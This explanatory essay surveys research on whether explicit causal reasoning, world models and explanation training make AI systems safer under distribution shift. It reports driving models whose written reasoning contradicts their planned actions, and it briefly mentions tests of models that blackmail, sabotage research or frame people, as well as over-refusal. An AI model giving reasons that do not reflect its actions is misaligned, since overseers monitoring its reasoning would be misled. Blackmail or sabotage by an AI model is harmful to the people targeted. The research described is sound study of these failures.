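# Does Explicit Causal Reasoning Make AI Systems Behave More Safely in Unfamiliar Conditions?

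## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems that drive cars, control robots or answer questions learn mainly from examples, such as recordings of human drivers, demonstrations of a gripper lifting a cup, or transcripts of good answers. They perform well in situations that resemble the examples and less reliably in others. Dangerous situations tend to be rare, so the training data contains few of them. Explicit causal reasoning is one proposed remedy. Developers get a system to write out reasons before it acts, give it a model of cause and effect, or train it on explanations of why some conduct is right. They hope that a system with reasons as well as examples will act safely in situations that no example covers.

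Vision-language-action models take camera images and text and output movements for a car or robot. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied these models by editing hazards into photographs of real roads. When they added a cyclist to one photograph, a driving model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up.

The car drove wrongly even though its written reasoning was right, so someone who checked only the text would have judged the system safe. To tell whether reasoning makes such a system safer, we need to know whether the text influenced the car's movement and whether the car would have driven differently without it.

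### Distribution shift and shortcuts

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a system's training data and the conditions in which it is used. Researchers call data from the new conditions out-of-distribution. The shift can be mild or severe. Foutter and colleagues trained their models on American roads, then tested them on German roads and again on German scenes with fires and oncoming vehicles edited in.

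Shift does harm largely because models rely on shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes several examples. Image classifiers that recognised cows in pastures failed on cows at the beach because they relied on the grass. Another system detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but did poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals.

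In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures that kept this arrangement but guessed at random on pictures that didn't. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the training pictures equally well, so the network could not have learned from the data that shape was the intended answer. An ordinary test, drawn from the same source as the training data, cannot expose this kind of mistake.

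In systems that act, shortcuts take a form known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes it for imitation learning, which trains a policy (a rule from observations to actions) to copy an expert. The paper's example compares two driving policies, one that sees the road and the dashboard and one that sees the road with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first policy learns to brake when the light is on, and it makes few errors on recorded data. When that policy drives without a human braking, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy has no cue to brake. The policy that can't see the dashboard attends to the pedestrian instead and drives well.

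The policy treats the brake light as a cause of braking, when it is an effect. An intervention would reveal the error. Intervening means changing one variable on purpose, while holding the rest fixed, to see what depends on it. Switching the light on by hand does not make the human driver brake. Recordings provide p(A | X), the probability of action A given that X is observed, but robust driving requires p(A | do(X)), the probability of A when something sets X from outside. For the brake light, p(brake | light on) is close to 1, while p(brake | do(light on)) is only the driver's ordinary rate of braking. de Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, estimating such interventional probabilities correctly requires learning the correct causal graph.

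They also cite another team's driving results in scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy with access to the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one without it, but drove worse. It averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy, though the counts varied widely.

Researchers are still studying this problem. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) tests driving policies on camera frames with icons along the top edge that, like a brake light, depend on the expert's action. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) addresses the same problem in robots. In November 2026, Oh and Lee's *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* still described shortcut learning as an open challenge for systems that learn to drive directly from sensor data.

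### What "explicit causal reasoning" covers

The phrase covers three quite different techniques, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The most common is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its answer or action. A driving model faced with the fallen tree could write that the tree blocks the lane, that the neighbouring lane is clear and that the dashed centre line permits crossing, and conclude that it should change lanes. The model may never have trained on a fallen tree, but the steps draw on general knowledge its underlying language model learned elsewhere, and they break an unfamiliar problem into familiar parts. NVIDIA (2025), in *Alpamayo-R1*, makes this argument for its own driving model and adds that the text must be of the right kind. Many existing driving data sets contain traces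 that advise the car to be cautious without naming a decision, or cite "sunny weather" as a reason. Some mention events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. NVIDIA therefore built a data set in which each trace ties visible evidence to a specific driving decision.

A world model works differently and need not involve any text. It is a learned predictor of how the environment will develop, given its state and the system's actions. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a probability distribution over future states, conditional on the history so far and a candidate sequence of actions. A car with such a model can predict the outcomes of braking, swerving and carrying on, and choose the action with the best predicted outcome. It doesn't need an example of the right response to a tree, as long as its predictions are accurate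 for trees.

Causality matters because of that proviso. A causal model describes which variables influence which, and can predict what happens when one of them is changed from outside. A world model may not do this. Wang and colleagues distinguish models that produce plausible futures from models that also predict how different actions would change those futures, and they stress that a realistic-looking prediction does not show that a model can do the latter. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) accordingly reserves the term "causal world model" for one that approximates the effects of interventions. The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart from outside. *CausalWM* (2026) observes that when models keep their physical knowledge in a compressed internal state, one can hardly tell whether they have captured the causal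 variables or found correlations that happened to fit the training data.

In explanation training, developers train a model on reasons for behaviour as well as examples of it. When Anthropic announced the constitution for its Claude models, a document describing the values and conduct it wants from them, it gave the rationale that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". In the constitution itself, Anthropic says it wants Claude to identify the best action in situations that rules might not cover. The idea is that a principle applies to more cases than those used to teach it. A model trained this way may write no reasons when it acts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) use "reasoning" to mean the explanation a model gives a user, and their training data for these experiments contained no private thinking. The link to causality is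 also looser here. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong may mention its consequences, but it is a justification, and nobody could use it to predict what happens when a variable changes.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Reasoning makes the system safer" can mean three things, each of which needs its own test.

One version of the question is whether systems that reason behave better under distribution shift than systems that do not. Researchers can test this by comparing how often the two fail on out-of-distribution cases. NVIDIA reports that in simulation Alpamayo-R1 left the road 35% less often than a baseline that only outputs a path, and had 25% fewer close encounters. Such results matter to anyone choosing which car to put on the road, but they do not identify the cause of the improvement, because a reasoning system often also has more labelled data, more training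 and more computing time per decision.

A stronger claim is that the reasoning causes the gain. Testing it requires an ablation, in which researchers retrain or rerun a system with one component removed and everything else unchanged. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) did this with driving models. Removing the chain-of-thought barely changed the quality of the planned paths, while removing the car's own state and navigation information lowered it sharply. But retraining without reasoning traces measures their total effect, including what the model learns from them during training. It doesn't show whether the trace steers the car at the moment of decision. To test that, researchers have to alter the trace while the model runs and check whether the action changes to match.

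The strongest claim is that any benefit comes from the causal content of the reasoning, rather than from writing something or thinking for longer. Testing this claim requires keeping the reasoning and varying only its content. For world models, *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) has a suitable design. It compares four kinds of agent: one with no world model, one that predicts from observed sequences of events, one that uses causal dependencies recovered from the effects of interventions, and one that is given the true causal structure. The informative comparison is between the agent that predicts from sequences and the two that have causal structure, because an advantage over the agent with no model could come from any kind of prediction.

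Oh and Lee found that counterfactual reasoning changed the behaviour of driving models, but they found no sign that its causal content produced the change. They trained models on accident videos with and without this reasoning, which asks whether the accident would have happened had its cause been absent. The models that wrote such reasoning chose to stop or slow down more often. Oh and Lee then hid either the object that caused the accident or an irrelevant one. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden. Most of the models reacted about equally to both: one Qwen model trained with the reasoning changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was hidden and in 55% when an irrelevant object was. Hiding a patch of background had nearly the same effect, which suggests that the models are also sensitive to any edit of the image, and this could mask some real sensitivity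 to causes.

If only the weakest claim holds, a developer might get the same benefit more cheaply from more data. If reasoning helps regardless of its content, checking reasoning traces for causal accuracy is wasted effort.

### Functional and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues distinguish two properties a trace may have. Functional reasoning improves performance, whether or not it reflects how the decision was made. Faithful reasoning reflects the process that produced the action.

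A reasoning trace is faithful only if it is a mediator, a step through which a cause produces its effect. The scene should shape the reasoning, which should then shape the car's movement. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in the trace, the car should plan a right turn, and the camera image should not bypass the trace and restore the original plan. If the decision was made on other grounds and the text merely accompanies it, the text is a rationalization. Song and colleagues suspect this of the models they trained, whose reasoning they describe as a byproduct of training.

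A trace can be functional without being faithful. In a further test on ordinary driving, Oh and Lee found that a model trained with counterfactual reasoning planned noticeable sideways movements in 3% of cases, compared with 9% for the same model trained without it. Most recorded driving goes straight ahead, so a habit of driving straight lowers the average error. This may explain some of the gains other researchers have credited to such reasoning. If so, the training improves the score, but the trace describes causes in the scene and does not reveal the habit behind the improvement.

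A trace can also be faithful when the car behaves unsafely. Suppose the vision system misses the tree, the model writes "the road is clear", and the car drives on because of that sentence and hits the tree. The trace is faithful because it gives the actual reason the car drove on. Foutter and colleagues found a milder tension, between consistency and accuracy, when they rewarded a model for agreement between scene, reasons and planned path. Its outputs were fully consistent 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but its average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. They point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model can write a coherent explanation for a decision it reached some other way.

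Functional reasoning can prevent an accident directly, while faithful reasoning lets a person or a monitoring program anticipate a bad decision, even when the reasoning is poor. In the fallen tree case, the trace neither prevented an accident nor gave warning of a bad decision.

### What counts as safe behaviour

For cars, the most direct measures of safety are collisions, departures from the road and close encounters. Another is hazard response, meaning whether the planned path changes sensibly when a danger appears. Many studies report only how far the planned path lies from the one a human driver took. This is a weak substitute, because a small error can put a car into a cyclist while a large one can be a harmless detour. Excess caution should also count against a system, but a test made up entirely of hazards would score it as safe. On normal driving videos without accidents, Oh and Lee's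 models with counterfactual reasoning selected stopping or slowing down in 61 to 69% of cases, compared with 12 to 25% for those without it.

With robots, the concern is physical harm, such as striking a person, crushing an object or spilling something hot. Robot studies often measure task success, which differs from safety because a robot can fail a task without causing harm, or complete it and injure someone in the process.

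Language models can do harm by complying with a dangerous request. They can also make the opposite mistake, over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test that contains only harmful requests. A model that uses tools can also take harmful action that nobody asked for. Kutasov and colleagues measure this in fictional scenarios that give a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

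## What theory says about causal knowledge under changed conditions

A theoretical argument supports the belief that causal content matters. The argument predates any system that writes out its reasons, and it concerns causal knowledge in general, whether held as text, equations or the settings of a neural network.

### Why some predictions survive a change

Causal theory models the world as a set of mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes and some chance. In a warehouse, a person's body heat produces a signal in a sensor, and the site's clothing rules determine whether that person wears a safety vest. At another site, the clothing rules may differ, but bodies give off the same heat. A prediction that depends only on unchanged mechanisms stays as accurate as before, while a correlation that depends on a changed mechanism can weaken, vanish or reverse. As *Partial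 Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) notes, no predictor comes with a guarantee if the old and new conditions differ arbitrarily, so the justification for generalizing must come from the mechanisms they share.

The notation do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside, as in the brake-light example. A causal model gives the probability of any combination of values as a product of factors, one for each variable. Each factor is the probability of that variable's value given the values of its direct causes. To calculate the effect of do(X = x), we delete the factor for X, fix X at x and leave the other factors as they were. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y after this operation.

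Interventions on other variables don't change how Y depends on its direct causes, so a predictor that correctly estimates Y from those causes at one site should work at the next. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) states the resulting guarantee. If the inputs include every direct cause of Y, and the new conditions arise only from interventions on the inputs, then the predictor built on the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error over all such interventions, however large. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so another predictor may do better in a particular new condition.

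### A robot that must stop for people

A hypothetical example shows why that qualification matters. A warehouse robot must stop whenever a person is in its path, and its designers can choose between two cues. Cue A is a safety vest. At the training site, 95% of people wear one, and the camera never detects a vest without a person in it. Cue B is a body sensor, which misses 10% of people at every site.

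In the training data, a person is present whenever a vest is, so P(person | vest) is 1. Hanging a vest on a hook in the aisle does not put anyone there, so P(person | do(vest)) is only the ordinary chance that someone is in the aisle. Likewise, a person who takes off the vest is still in the robot's path.

Cue A misses everyone who isn't wearing a vest, so its miss rate follows directly from the clothing rules:

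| Site | People wearing vests | Missed by cue A (vest) | Missed by cue B (sensor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training site | 95% | 5% | 10% |
| New site, similar rules | 92% | 8% | 10% |
| New site, few vests | 20% | 80% | 10% |

The sensor, which is the stable cue, is the better choice only when fewer than 90% of people wear vests. At the site with similar rules, the shift has made the vest cue noticeably less reliable without affecting the sensor, but the vest cue is still the better choice. At the site with few vests, a robot relying on the vest cue would drive at four out of five people.

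Both cues are effects of a person being in the aisle, not causes of it. The sensor is reliable because the link from body to signal is the same everywhere. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of a doctor who would lose useful information by predicting illness from its causes and ignoring the symptoms. Causal knowledge lets a designer work out which links a change of site would disturb, but that doesn't mean the designer should keep only the causes.

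### The theorem of Richens and Everitt

Causal knowledge can help an agent cope with changed conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have causal knowledge if it copes with a wide enough range of shifts.

They describe the environment by a causal model whose variables take finitely many values and include all common causes. The agent observes some or none of these variables and makes one decision. The decision and the environment determine a utility, a number that measures how well things turned out. The theorem assumes that the decision does not influence the parts of the environment that affect utility, as when a classifier labels an X-ray. It also assumes that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves. Otherwise, an agent could follow a single rule everywhere without knowing anything about the environment.

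Regret is the expected utility that an agent loses by not following the best policy. Write σ for a shift, π_σ for the policy the agent follows after it and π*_σ for the best policy after it. The agent satisfies a regret bound δ if

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

for every shift in the set. That set is very large. It contains every local intervention, which means any change to a variable's value by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing the value, adding a constant to it or turning yes into no. Interventions on several variables at once count, as do random mixtures of interventions and the hiding of some of the agent's inputs. The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, and therefore makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that has to detect the shift for itself needs at least as much knowledge.

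If δ is zero, someone who knows the utility function and can look up the agent's policy under each shift can reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the outcome but not its average. If δ is above zero, the reconstruction is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to δ while δ is small, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to calculate low-regret policies for all these shifts.

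The proof works by extracting the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the robot in the warehouse can't see the aisle, but someone tells it how the aisle has been set up. Going ahead is worth 1 if the aisle is empty and −9 if a person is there. Stopping is worth 0. We want to find out from the robot's choices alone whether opening the loading door brings people into the aisle.

1. Find two interventions that call for different decisions. If we hold the door open, there is an unknown probability p that someone is in the aisle, so going ahead is worth 1 − 10p on average. Say that p is above 0.1, so the robot stops. If we clear the aisle instead, going ahead is worth 1, and the robot goes.
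2. Mix them. With probability q we hold the door open, and otherwise we clear the aisle. Going ahead is now worth 1 − 10pq.
3. Raise q from 0 to 1 and note where the robot switches from going to stopping. At that point both decisions are equally good, so 1 − 10pq = 0 and p = 1/(10q). A switch at q = 1/3 means that p is 0.3.
4. Repeat with the door held shut. A switch at q = 1/2 means that p is now 0.2. The door therefore influences whether people are in the aisle, and we know by how much.

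A robot that was wrong about the door's effect would switch at the wrong value of q and lose utility on every mixture between that value and the correct one, so low regret requires the recovered probabilities to be close to the true ones. Richens and Everitt then work backward from effects to causes, using the links they have already recovered to solve for the next, until they have covered everything that influences the utility.

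The paper's example is a doctor who transfers to a ward where every patient has received some treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on the new patients, so can make good decisions only by knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that performed as well as the doctor across many such transfers would need the same knowledge.

The theorem also implies that if a robust policy encodes the direction of cause and effect, its training data must contain enough information to determine that direction. Records of two variables generally don't, since the same correlation fits either direction. No learning method can use such records to guarantee low regret across the whole set of shifts unless some further assumption about the data holds. A driving model that learns only from recordings faces this limit regardless of its architecture.

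The first assumption seems to exclude cars and robots, since their actions change their surroundings. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a car that alters the traffic around it by changing lanes. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this assumption, proving that robust agents must learn the causal model even when their actions affect the environment.

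### New goals in a familiar environment

A year after the first theorem, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *General agents contain world models*, in which an agent stays in one environment but must achieve many goals. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, and the agent sees its full state. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

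Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy contains a world model, in the sense that one can calculate from the policy how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They again use choices. They give the agent an either-or goal whose two halves exclude each other, and its first move reveals which half is more likely to succeed. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the recovered value is at most

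√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition happens half the time, the estimate of its probability recovered from a perfect agent with goals 51 steps deep is off by at most 0.1. Longer goals and fewer failures tighten this bound. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

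The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. For the same perfect agent and a transition that happens 1% of the time, the permitted error is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the bound allows a model in which the event never happens. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn some low-probability transitions. Dangerous situations are often rare, so an agent can be very capable over long tasks while the theorem gives no assurance that it anticipates accidents well. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a world model at all. They construct such an agent that acts perfectly, even though nothing about the environment's transitions can be inferred from its policy.

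The recovered model is also less than a full causal model. Suppose the state has two variables, one of which influences the other within the same time step. The transition probabilities are almost always compatible with either direction of influence, and an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which is right. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed surroundings requires strictly more causal knowledge than achieving new goals in familiar ones. A system's ability to perform a wide variety of tasks therefore does not show that it will withstand a distribution shift.

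Real agents act with some randomness, see only part of their surroundings and fail badly at some things. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the results to such agents by requiring low regret only on average. When an agent observes everything, the effects of its actions can still be approximately inferred from its policy. When it observes only part of its surroundings, it needs a memory that distinguishes histories with different likely futures to perform well. Nayebi also proves that even an optimal policy does not in general determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in the same case had the agent acted otherwise. Oh and Lee trained their driving models to answer a counterfactual question about accidents, but acting robustly does not by itself require the ability to answer it.

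### Knowledge in the policy and knowledge in words

These theorems are about behaviour, so they don't justify making AI systems write out causal reasons. They show that a certain pattern of choices contains enough information for an outsider to rebuild a causal model. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects to the term "world model" on these grounds. The term suggests a component inside the agent that it consults, while the proof shows only that someone with access to the agent's policies could infer its implied beliefs about causes. The post compares this with the classic result in economics that a person whose bets satisfy certain rules acts as if maximising some utility function, but need not represent that function mentally. Richens and colleagues accept the same limit for the 2025 result, which proves that the policy encodes a world model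 but leaves open whether the agent uses one to plan.

The theorems also don't require the knowledge to be verbal. The regret bound applies to what the car does, so a network that outputs only steering commands could satisfy it, while a model that describes the hazard ahead flawlessly could still violate it. The driving model that wrote that it should slow for a cyclist stated the causal knowledge correctly, but its policy still planned to speed up.

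The theorem implies that a robust agent has causal knowledge. To conclude that adding written reasoning will make an agent robust, one would also have to show at least that the writing brings in accurate causal knowledge and that the agent's action depends on it. The converse theorem doesn't establish either condition, because it starts from an accurate causal model of everything relevant and calculates the best policy from that model. A few sentences of chain-of-thought are neither that model nor that calculation. Written reasoning may still make an agent more robust, but only experiments can establish that it does.

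The theorem's set of shifts also differs from the shifts that a real system meets. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set need only part of the causal model, but they don't determine how much. Agents robust to a modest set of shifts could need very little of it.

### Causal features on sixteen real tasks

Nastl and Hardt studied the shifts that ordinary data contains, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set is divided into domains, such as different groups of people, so a model can be trained on some domains and tested on another.

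For each task they sorted the features using published research and, for some medical data, a practitioner's advice. They labelled a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it. They also defined a wider set of "arguably causal" features, which added those with a plausible but uncertain influence and those where influence runs in both directions. For some tasks they also identified anti-causal features, which the outcome influences. When predicting diabetes, they treated education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causal. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also changes how people live. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

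They then trained some 42,000 models on the different sets of features, using methods from decision-tree ensembles to recent neural networks. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one. The same was true of the wider causal set compared with the narrow one. Causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy from old to new domains either, and in 7 tasks the drop was significantly smaller with all features. The one apparent exception was predicting deaths in hospital, where the model with causal features kept its accuracy because it gave nearly everyone the more common answer. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

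The conclusion also held when Nastl and Hardt checked for mistakes in labelling features as causal. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the wider set and drew 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none of these variations beat the full set. The exceptions came from one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, where the better models left out the feature for the skill being tested, which is plainly a cause.

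This is strong evidence against the advice to keep the causes and discard everything else. It is weaker evidence about causal knowledge itself, because the comparison also changes how much information a model has, and a perfectly stable model can still have too little information to be useful. For hospital deaths, the narrow set contained 5 features out of 7,491. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal features predicted so little that the models mostly gave the majority answer.

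### How the theorem and the finding fit together

The warehouse example is consistent with both results. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers every site, including the one where 20% of people wear vests, sites where nobody does, and sites with vests hanging on hooks. Nastl and Hardt tested the shifts that happen to occur in surveys and hospital records, and most of these may resemble the site where 92% wear vests. At that site, the unstable cue has lost some accuracy but is still more accurate than the stable one. Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict the theory, and in their simulations causal features predicted better only after a strong shift.

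A predictor with all features can also use both cues, which is closer to what Nastl and Hardt compared. Suppose the robot stops if it sees a vest or the sensor fires, and the sensor's misses are unrelated to clothing. It would then miss 0.5% of people at the training site, 0.8% at the site with similar rules and 8% at the site with few vests. This is better than the sensor alone at all three sites, so the designers would gain nothing by discarding the vest cue.

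But a trained model may not combine the cues this well. Suppose someone is in the path 10% of the time, and the sensor also fires 1% of the time when the path is clear. At the training site, if the sensor fires and no vest is in view, the chance that a person is there is only one in three. A model trained to make as few errors as possible will therefore drive on, which means it relies on vests alone. At the site with few vests, it misses 80% of people, even though there is an 89% chance that a person is there when the sensor fires and no vest is in view. The designers could prevent this by penalizing a missed person more than twice as heavily as a needless stop during training. The model would then stop for either cue.

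Whether to use every available cue depends on which sites count. Using them all is better for average accuracy over typical shifts. A safety requirement gives more weight to the unusual site, where the vest-dependent robot misses sixteen times as many people as in training, and there it helps to know which cue will stop being reliable.

### Replies to Nastl and Hardt

Machlanski and colleagues re-examined three of the data sets with the largest gaps between causal models and models with all features, looking for concept shift, a change in the relation between a feature and the outcome. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, showed the largest concept shifts, while many non-causal features showed almost none. They argue that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables were influencing both the features and the outcome.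 In their simulation with one causal feature and several non-causal ones, the model with all features performed better when the relations stayed the same, but the causal model performed better when they reversed the sign of the non-causal relations in the test data.

This explains the finding but doesn't support the practical advice. A guarantee for models that use features with stable relations is of limited help if researchers who consult the literature can't identify those features.

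*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers hidden confounding as the explanation. A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome. When its distribution differs between environments, the relation between measured inputs and outcome changes too, even if every mechanism stays the same. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rises with the input within each environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls. Non-causal features can help because they carry indirect information about the hidden variable. A later presentation of the work, *When Shifts Happen*, reports that boosted decision trees reached 77.0% accuracy in new environments with all features and 69.9% with only the causal ones.

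Other work suggests that causal structure works better as a guide for a model than as a strict filter on its variables. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features from existing ones, using an approximate causal graph as a soft preference. On American census data, it kept 91 to 95% of its original performance when its developers moved it from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three shifts, a rival system that built features from correlations did worse than building no features at all. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), a model for critical care patients generalized well to new data when restricted to causal variables, but did better still with all variables.

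Benchmarks may also fail to show the advantage. Salaudeen (2024) argues in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a data set is a useful test of causal learning only if its shortcuts reverse or become much weaker in the new conditions. On other benchmarks, the model that does best in training tends to do best in the new conditions too, so the test can't separate models that rely on shortcuts from those that don't.

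### Invariant risk minimization

An algorithm may be able to choose the stable features when people can't do so reliably. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains on data from several environments and looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same predictor is optimal in all of them. Ordinary training pools the data and minimises the total error. In the warehouse example, the designers would train at two sites with different clothing rules. The absence of a vest would mean something different at each site, but the sensor's signal would mean the same thing at both, so the method should keep the sensor and drop the vest.

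It can do so only if the training sites differ in how often people wear vests. If 95% of people wore vests at every site, the data would not show that the vest is an unreliable cue. A cue can also be the same everywhere but unrelated to the outcome. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) gives the examples of backgrounds and processing artefacts that every source of images shares. Hidden confounders can also leave no invariant relation to find. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, invariant risk minimization learned much the same reversed relation as ordinary training.

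It has performed poorly on benchmarks. Nastl and Hardt tested it and four related methods on the eight tasks that had enough training domains, and none of them improved on a standard model with the arguably causal features. In one of Reddy and colleagues' comparisons, it reached 65.5% accuracy in new environments, compared with 80.9% for a standard neural network. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most methods designed for generalization only matched ordinary training on a set of difficult image and text benchmarks, though its own causally motivated method did somewhat better.

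Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons for such results. The training data usually doesn't determine which features are invariant, and even the invariant ones may predict the outcome poorly where the model will be used. They then consider a more favourable case, where developers have partial causal knowledge and a few labelled examples from the new conditions. The causal knowledge narrows the options to a short list of candidate predictors, and the developers use the examples to choose among them. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to the gap in error between the best candidate and the others, and that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Large shifts produce large gaps, so partial causal knowledge helps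 mainly when conditions have changed a lot. For the warehouse designers, telling the two cues apart at the site with similar rules would take thousands of labelled encounters and gain them two percentage points, while at the site with few vests a handful would be enough.

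## Small experiments in which the training data is fully known

To test how a system handles distribution shift, researchers need to know which conditions are new to it. They usually don't know this for large language models, because the training data is vast and mostly secret. A model that solves an unusual problem may have worked out the answer, or its training data may have contained a near-copy of the problem. Researchers instead invent a small world, such as bouncing balls or letter puzzles, and train a model on examples they generate themselves. They then know what is new to the model and can change one condition at a time.

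Some of these experiments train a network from scratch. Others fine-tune a model that a company has already trained, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In those cases the researchers control only the second stage of training.

### Learning the laws of motion from video

A model that predicts the next frames of a video is a simple world model. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models can learn physical laws from video. They simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding and a ball falling in an arc, and trained video models from scratch on up to 3 million clips. Each model then received the first three frames of a new clip, enough to work out each ball's velocity, and generated the rest.

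For constant motion, the largest model trained on all three scenarios had an average velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within the training range. This was close to the 0.010 error that the measuring method produced on the true clips. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data and larger models reduced the error inside the range but had no consistent effect outside it.

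The models seemed to be copying the closest training example. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on very slow and very fast balls. When given a ball at medium speed, it tended to generate a video in which the ball's speed drifted towards one of the speeds in the training data, which breaks the law of inertia. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 test cases. Colour had the most influence on what the models copied, followed by size, velocity and shape.

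The models were better at new combinations of familiar things. In another experiment, each scene contained four of eight types of object, and people judged whether the generated video looked physically wrong. For combinations absent from training, 67% of videos looked wrong when the training data covered 6 combinations, 18% when it covered 30 and 10% when it covered 60. The larger sets also contained more videos, but the share of videos that looked wrong for familiar combinations stayed at 2 to 3%, so the added variety probably explains most of the improvement.

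Video models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the survey *World Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about current ones. These models reproduce regularities such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but nothing in them enforces the underlying laws. The survey leaves open whether a system can learn a true model of an environment from watching video alone, or must also act and intervene. Richens and Everitt's theorem gives some reason to expect that it must, since passive observations often aren't enough to determine which variable influences which.

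### Good directions from a bad map

A system can also perform very well without an accurate model of its surroundings. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of start and end points 97% of the time.

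Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the models had learned the street map. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner with the same destination, the legal ways to continue are identical. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on a test of whether a model treats two such routes alike, where the true map scores 1. They also reconstructed a map from the directions produced by another model, which was trained on random walks through the city. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors could not explain these flaws, because directions from the true map, with errors added at the same rate, produced a much more accurate reconstruction.

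The errors led to invalid routes when the taxi had to take detours. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a different legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 1% of turns, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to below one in ten.

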